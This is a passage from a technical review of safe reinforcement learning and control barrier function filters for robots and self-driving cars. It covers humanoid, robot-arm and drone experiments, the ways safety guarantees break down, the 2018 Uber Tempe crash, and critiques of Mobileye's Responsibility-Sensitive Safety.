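With the filter removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. It had never experienced a collision, so it had not learned to avoid them. The extra reward term accounts for nearly all of the safety that remains without the filter, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the combined method had a success rate of 91.7%, while the rate with the reward term alone fell to 87.6%.

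The policy had learned most but not all of the constraint, so even the combined method failed in 73 of 1,000 runs without the filter, compared with 10 with it.

The real robot was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Its policy controls the 12 joints of the lower body 50 times a second. For walking, $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the robot locates with a depth camera. For stairs, $h$ is the distance between the moving foot and the front of the next step, so that the robot doesn't catch its toe. The researchers trained the policies in simulation with 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel, then ran the policies on the G1 without further learning.

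When commanded to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed its speed and direction and avoided it. It also climbed indoor and outdoor stairs without seeing them, by sensing the positions of its own joints. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the barrier, but climbed up and down with the CBF-RL policy.

These results do not guarantee safety on the real robot. The proof covers only a simplified model with the filter running, and on the G1 nothing checks the network's actions before the motors carry them out. Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran on the robot or how many failed, so the demonstrations show that the policy can avoid obstacles but not how reliably.

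The researchers left the filter out because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and a filter that receives noisy position estimates may make the wrong corrections. They argue that the policy learns during training to choose safe actions despite the noise. This is plausible, but the policy depends on the same camera that a filter would, and in the simple task the filter prevented most of the remaining failures.

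In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) re-implemented CBF-RL for three simulated machines that detect obstacles only at short range. Over 96 runs per machine, CBF-RL avoided collisions in 68% of runs with a point mass whose acceleration the policy controls, 56% with a simple car and 89% with a small drone. Their own method reached 95% to 100%, though they may have tuned it more carefully than CBF-RL. The results suggest that CBF-RL's high scores depended partly on an easy task in which the policy sets the robot's velocity directly.

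In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation, then removed the filter and ran them on a real four-wheeled robot. The robot drove at 0.2 metres per second in an arena 1.5 metres square and had to reach a goal without entering a circular obstacle zone. Cameras around the arena tracked its position.

The policy trained with a filter reached the goal, but it drove through the obstacle zone. Its estimates of future reward were high even inside the zone, because the filter had prevented it from learning what happened there. Another version used a weighted average of the policy's action and the filter's, and gradually reduced the filter's weight to zero during training. That policy learned to go around the zone, or to get out and continue to the goal if it entered.

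This comparison is based on ten recorded paths on the real robot, and the recoveries show that violations still happened. Gradually removing the filter also works only if mistakes during learning are acceptable. As the filter fades, the policy drives into the obstacle and learns from the penalty, which would break a hard constraint on a real machine.

Guerrier and colleagues also tried a version with a safety reward and no filter, which learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a similar version had a success rate of 91.9%. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues rewarded any progress towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded only arrival.

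### Learning on a physical arm

ATACOM, a method its developers described on Robohub, changes which actions the policy can choose. For example, if a point must stay on the surface of a sphere and the policy can choose only directions along that surface, the point stays on the sphere whatever the policy chooses, so the policy can explore at random. ATACOM constructs such a surface from the robot's constraints and converts each of the policy's choices into a movement along it.

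A joint limit doesn't define a surface by itself, because the joint may be anywhere on the permitted side. ATACOM therefore adds a variable, called a slack variable, for the remaining distance to the limit. The joint angle plus this distance must always equal the limit, and that equation defines a surface. Unlike the slack in a safety filter, this variable doesn't permit violations.

The constraint would hold exactly if the robot could adjust its direction continuously. But a computer adjusts the direction only at intervals, and between adjustments the robot moves in a straight line and slightly leaves the curved surface. On a circle with a radius of 1 metre, a 1-centimetre step along the tangent ends 0.05 millimetres outside the circle. After 100 such steps, the error is about 5 millimetres. Halving the step length halves the error over the same distance. ATACOM also adds a correction that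 steers the robot back towards the surface, which keeps violations small but does not eliminate them.

In 2021 the researchers tested ATACOM only in simulated air hockey, in which a robot arm hits a puck without striking the table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) reports that the method learned a safe policy in an experiment with a real air-hockey robot. It also proves that violations stay within a bound under disturbances. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to learning on a physical machine under hard constraints, although "safe" here includes small violations.

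The constraints in air hockey mostly protect the robot and the table, whose positions engineers know in advance. People are harder to protect because they move on their own. The researchers compare the problem to a prey animal that avoids each predator at every step but still ends up surrounded. ATACOM can't rule out that outcome because it considers only the current step. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the method further and returns to simulation for its three tests, two with air-hockey arms and one with a drone.

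### An arm working near people

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, ran learned policies on a Franka arm in three tasks that involved close contact with people. The arm sorted blocks while a person removed others from the same table, took a block from a person's hand, and fed someone with a fork. The policies learned from 50 recorded human demonstrations per task rather than by trial and error.

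Their filter, called PACS, changes only the arm's speed, never its path. Many times a second, it combines the next part of the planned movement with a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It then calculates everywhere the arm could be during that time and everywhere the person could reach. If the two regions could meet while the arm was moving too fast, the arm follows its backup policy, which is the last braking manoeuvre that passed this test.

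What counts as "too fast" depends on the task. During sorting, the arm must stop completely before any contact is possible. In the other tasks contact is unavoidable, so the limit applies to the energy of the impact. The limit is 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 for the face. If the moving parts had an effective mass of 1 kilogram, these limits would correspond to speeds of about 73, 17 and 4.5 centimetres per second.

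Römer and colleagues ran each combination of task and policy 30 times with the filter and 30 times without it.

| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, second policy | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

There were no violations in any of the 120 runs with the filter, and at least one in every run without it. A run counted as unsafe whenever the arm was moving too fast at a place the person could have reached, so a violation was not necessarily a collision. For the feeding runs, the researchers used a printed face with a hole for the mouth and tried the task with a real person only as a separate demonstration.

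PACS had almost no effect on how often the arm completed its task. On sorting, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS, but in only 43% with a filter based on control barrier functions. The barrier filter pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions that didn't appear in the demonstrations, and the policy often couldn't recover. A policy trained with the barrier filter might have coped better. But braking along the path, as PACS does, has an advantage with any policy that learns from demonstrations, as long as stopping is safe.

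The 120 runs are too few to rule out rare failures. If a system has no violations in $n$ independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). This is about 10% for 30 runs and 2.5%, or one violation in 40 runs, for 120 runs. The result applies only to similar tasks, people and equipment. The evidence for PACS is stronger when these runs are combined with a proof, which depends on correct limits for how fast people move and how accurately the sensors locate them.

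### The experiments compared

| Study | Machine | Constraint | Where it learned | Filter in use | Trials, violations and performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | real car | safety driver's judgement | on the car | no, a safety driver | learned in a handful of runs; driver intervened |
| *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety* | real truck | safe distance | no learning | barrier controller | repeated runs with similar results |
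| Squires and colleagues | simulated car | road edges, speed and distance | simulation | yes | no violations in training; reward matched the best unconstrained algorithm |
| Zhou and colleagues | simulated drifting car | within 1.5 m of the path | simulation | yes | early runs ended over 5 m off; average deviation 26% lower than without filter |
| Xu and Alrifaee | simulated model cars | none; penalty for unsafe actions | simulation | no | best score 8.5, against 7.7 for the best alternative |
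| Yang and colleagues | real humanoid | distance to obstacles and stair edges | simulation | no | avoided obstacles and climbed stairs; number of trials not reported |
| Guerrier and colleagues | real wheeled robot | distance to an obstacle zone | simulation | no | ten recorded paths; violations even with the best method |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* | real air-hockey arm | joint limits and collisions | real-world experiment | built into the actions | learned a safe policy; small violations possible |
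| Römer and colleagues | real arm near people | no contact, or low-energy contact | recorded demonstrations | yes | no violations in 120 runs; 80% success, against 79% without filter |

None of the nine systems learned by trial and error on a physical machine while working near people under a hard constraint. Only the car and the air-hockey arm learned on physical machines. The car had no hard constraint, and the arm's constraints did not have to account for people moving nearby. The Franka arm worked near people under a hard constraint, but it had finished learning before the tests began.

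A filter like PACS could in principle supervise such a learner. The learner would try far stranger movements than a policy trained on human demonstrations, and the safety of people nearby would depend entirely on the filter's assumptions being correct.

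## When does the mathematical guarantee fail to hold?

A barrier proof holds only if its assumptions are true. For the car following another, it assumes that the filter has an accurate model of the car and the true gap and speeds, that commands take effect immediately, and that the driver ahead brakes no harder than expected. It also assumes that every state in the set has a permitted action, and whether one exists depends on the strength of the brakes. If one of these assumptions is false, the filter will often still find an action that satisfies its condition, so the failure of the guarantee can't be detected from the calculation.

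### Grip, payload and wear

A tyre's braking force can't exceed the weight on the tyre multiplied by the road's friction coefficient. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto et al., 2026) uses a coefficient of 1.0 for a normal road and 0.25 for black ice. At 20 metres per second, a car then needs at least 20 metres to stop on the normal road and 82 metres on the ice. A barrier function built for the normal road would let the car come within 20 metres of a stationary vehicle at that speed. On ice, the car would then crash unless it could steer around the vehicle.

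Load and brake wear increase stopping distance when the brakes, rather than the tyres, limit deceleration. If the brakes can slow a 1,500-kilogram car at 8 metres per second squared, adding 300 kilograms reduces that to 6.7, and the stopping distance from 30 metres per second rises from 56 metres to about 67. If wear reduces the braking force by a tenth, the car without the extra load needs about 62 metres.

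A machine with little force to spare is even more sensitive. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) made a simulated drone 5% heavier. Its rotors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half that reserve. The drone sank below its minimum altitude in every run, even when the filter had an exact physical model of the original drone.

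The usual fix is a *robust* barrier condition, which assumes the worst error within a stated bound. Suppose again that the car 40 metres behind a slower one has brakes that may fall short by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. The filter now has to command −2.17 instead of −1.67. This restores the guarantee that $h \ge 0$, but the car also brakes harder when its brakes work perfectly, and in steady traffic it keeps 1.8 metres more distance than the rule requires. Uncertain grip requires a much larger margin: a car that has to be able to stop on unexpected ice must leave 82 metres on every road, four times what it normally needs.

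*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) does not need an accurate estimate of the grip. It uses a simple vehicle model to predict the direction in which the controls will change $h$, and statistics on how the car's body has responded to estimate how wrong that model may be. Its condition limits the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. The drawback is that the guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and for each step rather than a whole run.

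Kim and colleagues, whose method keeps several escape manoeuvres available, simulated a three-lane road with a patch of black ice and one or two obstacles on the patch. The filter received the new friction value only when the car drove onto the ice. A backup barrier function that relied on braking was valid on the normal road, but at 10 metres per second it failed in 62 of 100 trials, either because the car collided or because no permitted action was left. When the backup policy was a fixed change to the left lane, it failed in 34 trials.

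Their own filter simulates four manoeuvres over the next three seconds: braking, changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right, and carrying on. It discards any that would violate the constraint, picks the remaining one that leaves the widest choice of actions, and then corrects the proposal in the usual way. This filter had no failures in 100 trials, though its true failure rate could still be about 3%. The simulated car brakes only with its rear wheels, so the test probably understates how useful braking would be in a real car.

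This approach gives a shorter guarantee. A successful simulation shows that a manoeuvre is safe for three seconds, assuming the current friction estimate is correct, but doesn't ensure that another safe manoeuvre will exist afterwards. If all four manoeuvres fail in simulation, the filter carries out the least bad one.

### Why calibrated error margins fail

When nobody can state a bound on the model's error, a designer can try to measure one. Kushwaha and Biron examined this approach with a *Koopman model*. Such a model describes the machine by a longer list of quantities than its ordinary state, chosen so that the next list is nearly a linear function of the present list and the action. This keeps the filter's program easy to solve. A margin ρ covers the remaining error:

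$$h(\text{predicted next state}) \ge (1 - \eta)\,h(s_t) + \rho$$

A designer normally collects data with an existing policy, fits the model to part of the data, and uses the rest to choose a margin ρ that covers 95% of the prediction errors. On new runs of the same policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of the errors. On policies trained with reinforcement learning, it typically covered 31% of the errors for one drone task, and in the worst case on the drones it covered 3%.

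The cause was that the policy that collected the drone data added only slight random variation to its actions, so about 3% of the variation in them was independent of the state. Similarly, if a driver always brakes by the same amount at a given gap, a recording shows what happens at each gap but not how much of that the brakes caused. The fitted model's estimates of how the drone's four motors affected its vertical speed were off by 37% to 352%, and for one motor the direction was wrong. The model's predictions were still good as long as the drone was flown by a policy that behaved like the one that had collected the data.

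Training changes how both the policy and the filter that corrects it behave. The margin affects which actions the filter permits, those actions determine which states the drone visits, and the states determine how large the errors are. A margin measured before training is therefore based on errors from different states and may not cover the errors that occur afterward.

Measuring the margin again on the new policy restored the coverage, but the margin became 5 to 13 times as large. The motors then had too little power to satisfy the altitude conditions reliably. Collecting the data with much larger random variations worked better and raised typical coverage on the drone tasks to 88–96%. But these variations also made the drone more likely to go out of control during data collection, which is a serious drawback on a real machine.

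Even a correct 95% margin applies only to each step separately. By the simplest calculation, guaranteeing a whole 110-second run of 1,100 steps with 95% probability requires an error probability of at most 0.05 / 1,100, or 1 in 22,000, at each step. The designer would need at least 22,000 representative measurements to set that margin.

Kushwaha and Biron test the complete system. They freeze the policy and the filter, run them together 300 times, and accept the combination if at most 8 runs are unsafe. Passing this test establishes with 95% confidence that the probability of an unsafe run is at most 5%, even if the model is wrong. The certificate no longer applies if the policy or environment changes. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high for a car.

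Poor coverage doesn't always lead to violations, because an error beyond the margin matters only when the system is close to a constraint. On the drone tasks, at most 3% of steps were that close. But a policy that earns its reward at the edge of the safe set needs an accurate margin at almost every step.

A learned barrier function can fail for a similar reason. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, trained one for a robot arm with seven joints, using example movements from a planner that ignored obstacles. The corrected planner reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of tests with one fixed obstacle, but in only 33.0% with randomly placed obstacles. They attribute the drop to the corrections, which led the arm into configurations that the uncorrected planner had never visited.

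### The pedestrian in Tempe

A filter calculates $h$ from the positions and speeds that the perception software supplies. If that software misses a pedestrian, the filter puts no barrier around her, and if it predicts her path incorrectly, the barrier is in the wrong place.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A computer was driving, and a human operator was supposed to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined from the car's data that it was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) when its radar first detected her.

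| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, not in the car's path |
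| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's tracking history, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. Whenever a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed she was a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

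At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could have managed about 9 on that road. At that limit, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if the brakes had reached full force immediately. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond Uber's limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

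The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. Because braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

A barrier filter with the same estimates and braking limits would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The filter would have needed an accurate prediction of Herzberg's path more than two seconds before impact, when the software still placed her outside the car's path.

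The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, to watch the road. It also criticized Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and safety culture. The car's original Volvo emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

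Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to stop suppressing emergency braking. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Barriers that allow for measurement error

Measurement-robust barrier functions deal with a milder problem, in which the software detects the right object but measures it imprecisely. The filter permits an action only if the barrier condition holds for every state consistent with the measurement.

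For the car that is 40 metres behind a slower one, suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 2 metres and the speed of the car ahead by 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the margin is 2 metres instead of 4 and the other car is travelling at 14 metres per second instead of 15. The acceleration may then be at most

$$a \le \frac{14 - 20 + 0.5 \times 2}{1.8} = -2.78$$

metres per second squared, compared with −1.67 for exact measurements. Better sensors therefore let the car drive less cautiously, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

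On some machines, an error in the measured state also makes the effect of the action uncertain. The margin then has to grow with the size of the action, and the filter must solve a *second-order cone program*, which is a little harder than a quadratic program but still tractable. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined measurement-robust conditions with backup policies in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They tested the result on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

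When a neural network extracts the state from camera images, somebody has to find a bound on the network's error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) ties this bound to the density of the training data. The fewer similar examples the training data contains, the looser the bound and the more the filter restricts the machine's movement. Developers are likely to have few examples of unusual situations, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

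Error bounds of this kind do not cover a pedestrian whom the software has missed, because a bound of 2 metres is useless if the software has no estimate of her position. Kim and colleagues assume that the perceived safe set already allows for sensing errors, and they leave the design of such perception systems to others.

A designer can allow for hidden people by assuming that someone may step out of any place the sensors can't see. If a parked van hides the kerb 10 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared may drive no faster than about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour. This assumption makes the car slow down at every parked van, and it doesn't help when the software fails to detect a person in plain view.

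### Delay, sampling and computing time

The limit of 12.6 metres per second also holds only if the car brakes the instant the person appears. In practice, sensors take time to measure, software to process the data, and brakes to build up pressure.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the total delay is 0.2 seconds. The car covers

$$20 \times 0.2 = 4 \text{ metres}$$

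before anything happens. With brakes of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a filter that ignores the delay orders full braking at 25 metres. The brakes take effect at 21 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 21} = 8 \text{ metres per second,}$$

or 29 kilometres per hour. A delay that uses up only 4 metres has turned a safe stop into a serious crash.

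If the delay is known and constant, the filter can predict where the car will be when the command takes effect and apply the barrier condition to that state. In the example, it would command full braking at 29 metres. The prediction uses the same model of the car as the rest of the filter, so errors in the model now affect both the prediction and the barrier condition. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, adds that delays in real communication networks vary at random and that some messages never arrive. A designer who wants certainty has to assume the longest possible delay, but when a message is lost, the delay has no upper limit.

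The policy has a related problem, because what happens next also depends on commands that are still on their way to the motors, and the latest observation no longer captures this. One remedy Alves Neto describes is to give the policy a history of earlier states and actions. For the car, including two earlier steps increases the number of inputs from three to eleven, which slows learning.

How much a delay matters depends on the machine. In experiments by Kushwaha and Biron, delaying every action by one step caused no violations on the drone tasks. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the filter kept every run safe without the delay, but 93% to 100% of runs were unsafe with it. None of the margins they tried compensated for the delay.

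Even without a delay, the barrier condition may fail between two of the filter's checks. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that, to prevent this, the two sides of the condition must differ by at least $L\,\Delta t$ at each check, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast they can approach each other and $\Delta t$ is the time until the next check.

In the car-following example, suppose the car ahead suddenly brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The surplus in the barrier condition then shrinks by about 0.7 metres per second in a tenth of a second. For the guarantee to hold, the following car must brake harder from the start, by about 0.4 metres per second squared more than the original 1.67. With checks every hundredth of a second, the extra braking would be about 0.04 metres per second squared.

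Frequent checks require fast computation. The filter in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) keeps a car within road boundaries of any shape and runs up to 40 times a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers half a metre between checks.

In the black-ice test by Kim and colleagues, neither their method nor an older one that also compares several manoeuvres had any failures, but the older method took 494 milliseconds per step on a laptop, while theirs took 6. The car's controller chose a new action every 50 milliseconds, so the older method would have been about ten times too slow on a road. The published times are averages, but a hard constraint requires even the slowest step to finish in time.

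### Predicting other people

A filter can control the car's braking and steering but not other people's movements, so it needs some assumption about what they will do. The safest assumption is that they may do anything physically possible.

Requiring a car to keep a safe gap from every vehicle that might cut in quickly becomes unworkable in dense traffic. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must keep a gap of 36 metres under the half-speedometer rule. If the next lane has a vehicle every 30 metres, and any of them might cut in without warning, one is always less than 36 metres ahead, so the car is always in violation. If the car slows down, the vehicles in the next lane overtake it and each is briefly only a few metres ahead, so the car can satisfy the rule only by stopping.

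*Probabilistic prediction* gives less weight to unlikely movements. Wang and colleagues tested every method in 500 simulated runs, in which a robot crossed a 12-by-12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles that didn't cooperate with it. Each obstacle usually moved forward but could suddenly swerve to either side.

| Method | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Rule that expects others to share the avoiding | 47.4% |
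| Barrier filter with a fixed level of risk | 45.4% |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 41.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, filter added afterwards | 35.0% |
| Training with a barrier filter that ignores uncertainty | 16.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 2.6% |

The ordinary barrier filter did badly largely because the obstacles often left it with no permitted action, and the robot then couldn't evade them. DiffCVaR, Wang and colleagues' method, learns how much risk to accept from each nearby obstacle and how much extra distance to keep. It can therefore accept more risk from the obstacles that matter least at the moment.

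The proof explains little of the filter's low collision rate. Wang and colleagues allow a total risk of 0.5 at each step, which their calculation tightens to about 0.2. The guaranteed probability of avoiding every collision over a run of 70 steps is then $0.8^{70}$, or less than one in a million. A guarantee of 95% would require a limit of about 0.0007 per step, and a filter that strict would run out of permitted actions far more often. The filter also uses slack, considers only the three nearest obstacles, and receives the true probabilities of their movements from the simulator.

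*Interactive prediction* accounts for how people react to the machine. A driver merging into a busy lane relies on the next driver to make room, and a filter that ignores such reactions may never find a gap. But if the filter relies on them, the safety of the manoeuvre depends on the other driver's cooperation. The rule in the top row of the table assumes that each party does its share to avoid a collision. The obstacles in that comparison didn't, and the rule had the most collisions of the seven methods.

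Other people can also make a backup policy useless. Kim and colleagues simulated a delivery robot in a hospital corridor with stretchers approaching at 3 metres per second. The stretchers filled the corridor and were slightly faster than the robot, so neither stopping nor retreating was safe for long. With filters whose only backup policy was to retrace the robot's route, the robot reached its goal in at most 14% of 100 tests. When the backup options also included entering a nearby room, it reached its goal in 86% of tests, but 12% still ended in a collision or without a permitted action.

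### Too many states to check

Verifying a barrier function requires showing that every state in the set has at least one permitted action. As in reachability analysis, the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding variables also puts a larger share of those states close to the boundary, where the condition is hardest to satisfy.

Suppose the safe set allows each variable a certain range, and a state counts as close to the boundary if any variable is in the top or bottom 5% of its range. With three variables, as for the car, 27% of states are close to the boundary. The share rises to 72% with the 12 variables of a drone, and to 98% with 36 variables.

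Random testing can't fully replace checking that every state has a permitted action. If a million randomly chosen states all have one, the share of states without one is probably below three in a million. But a trained policy doesn't visit states at random, and it may spend much of its time in those few states.

Backup policies avoid most of this work but require more computation at each step. Yun and colleagues note that simulating the backup policy for longer covers more states but adds conditions to the filter's program.

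With a library of manoeuvres, the guarantee can fail if the library is too small. Kim and colleagues prove that if some safe manoeuvre stays at least half a metre from every obstacle, and a manoeuvre in the library always stays less than half a metre from that one, then the library also contains a safe manoeuvre. With four directions to choose from, the nearest manoeuvre in the library may be about 6 metres from the safe one after 8 metres of travel, but with 64 it is at most 0.4 metres away.

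One test used a simulated drone with 12 state variables among 45 moving obstacles. The filter failed in 8 of 100 trials with four directions and in none with 64, while the average computing time rose from 13 to 23 milliseconds. These directions were all horizontal, and covering climbs, dives and changes of speed as finely would take many more.

A humanoid robot has too many variables for a complete check. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained for the Unitree G1 controls 12 joints, each with an angle and a speed. The body's position, orientation and motion add 12 more variables, for a total of 36, not counting the arms. Their obstacle barrier therefore uses the simpler velocity model.

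This model leaves out balance, slipping feet and the time it takes to change stride. In the model, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second can stop at once. If the real robot needs another 0.4 seconds to finish its step, it travels 0.6 metres before stopping. Stopping sooner might make it fall, and a barrier that measures only the distance to an obstacle doesn't prevent falls. Kushwaha and Biron observed a similar problem in one of their drone tasks. The filter prevented every violation of the altitude limit, but the drone broke limits that had no barrier, such as those on speed and tilt, in 12.6% of steps.

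A more detailed model has its own difficulties because the forces on a leg change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Kushwaha and Biron's improved margins still covered only 53% and 64% of the prediction errors on two simulated legged machines. Adjusting the margins during training kept speed limit violations to at most 2.4% of steps. To certify one machine, a walker, they had to enlarge the margin so much that the walker lost almost 90% of its reward, largely because it moved very slowly.

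## Who decides which states are safe?

Even with accurate sensors, a correct model and strong brakes, a barrier enforces only the set of safe states that somebody has defined. In the car-following example, a 5-metre gap or a drivers' rule of thumb was enough. A company that puts driverless cars on public roads needs a definition that also covers lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and that courts and regulators might accept.

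### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed such a definition, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It breaks this duty into five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

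For the first rule, they calculate the shortest safe gap behind another car:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}$$

(or zero, if the result is negative). Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate $a$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$ until it stops.

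Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and $a$ is 3 metres per second squared. With $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$, the rear car covers 10.4 metres while reacting and 57.8 while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 43 metres. The table below shows how much the minimum gap depends on the assumed braking. The last column gives how many cars per hour one lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept the minimum gap.

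| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 68 m | 1,000 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,700 |

The half-speedometer rule would require 36 metres at this speed, so RSS can be stricter or laxer than the traditional advice, depending on its parameter values. One of these is the maximum braking of the car in front, which the rear car can't determine. Setting it too low risks a crash, while setting no limit means treating every moving car as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, perhaps with different ones for wet or icy roads.

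When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and requires the rear car to respond as the formula assumes. The gap may stay too short for a while, but the rear car won't hit the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm this for driving along a lane.

### Objections to RSS

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash, which is weaker than ensuring that it is never in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no stronger guarantee is possible. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to stop the car beside it from steering into it, and it could avoid this risk only by staying parked. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

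However, an injured passenger may not care who was to blame. A car could follow the distance rule and still be in many crashes if it often braked in ways that surprised human drivers. The rule about avoidable crashes partly addresses this problem by requiring the car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can. But that rule applies only once a crash is imminent, and doesn't require the car to drive predictably.

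*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign blame to the wrong party. Suppose a car breaks the distance rule by moving too close to the car in front to make room for an ambulance behind it. Under RSS, the car would be responsible for a collision that followed.

RSS also has to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this line depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car changing lanes must never make anyone else slow down, because a car that followed it would block traffic in most countries. The designer then has to decide how much braking the car may impose on others.

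*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) expresses this division with a control barrier function. It defines a road user's responsibility as their willingness to depart from their preferred action to satisfy the barrier condition. Suppose two merging cars must slow down by a total of 3 metres per second squared. If each driver expects the other to do 60% of the braking, each does only 40%. Together they do 80% of what is needed, so the barrier condition fails even though both drivers thought they were being reasonable.

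The most practical objections concern physics. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the distance formula with funding from Intel, which owned Mobileye. They calculated the gap needed between two cars at 25 metres per second, with no upper limit on how hard the front car might brake. A rear car that could brake at 9.8 metres per second squared needed 49 metres. On ice, with a twentieth of that braking, it needed 727 metres. Slopes and bends also reduce braking, and the front car may be on cleared tarmac while the car behind is on ice.

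Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes of 8 metres per second squared, comes up behind a lorry travelling at 15 that can brake at only 2. If the lorry brakes and the car reacts instantly, both need 56 metres to stop, so the formula requires no gap. But the car is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 19 metres on the lorry, so with any smaller gap it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The original proof covered only cases where the front vehicle has the stronger brakes. They add a second calculation for the other case and use the larger result.

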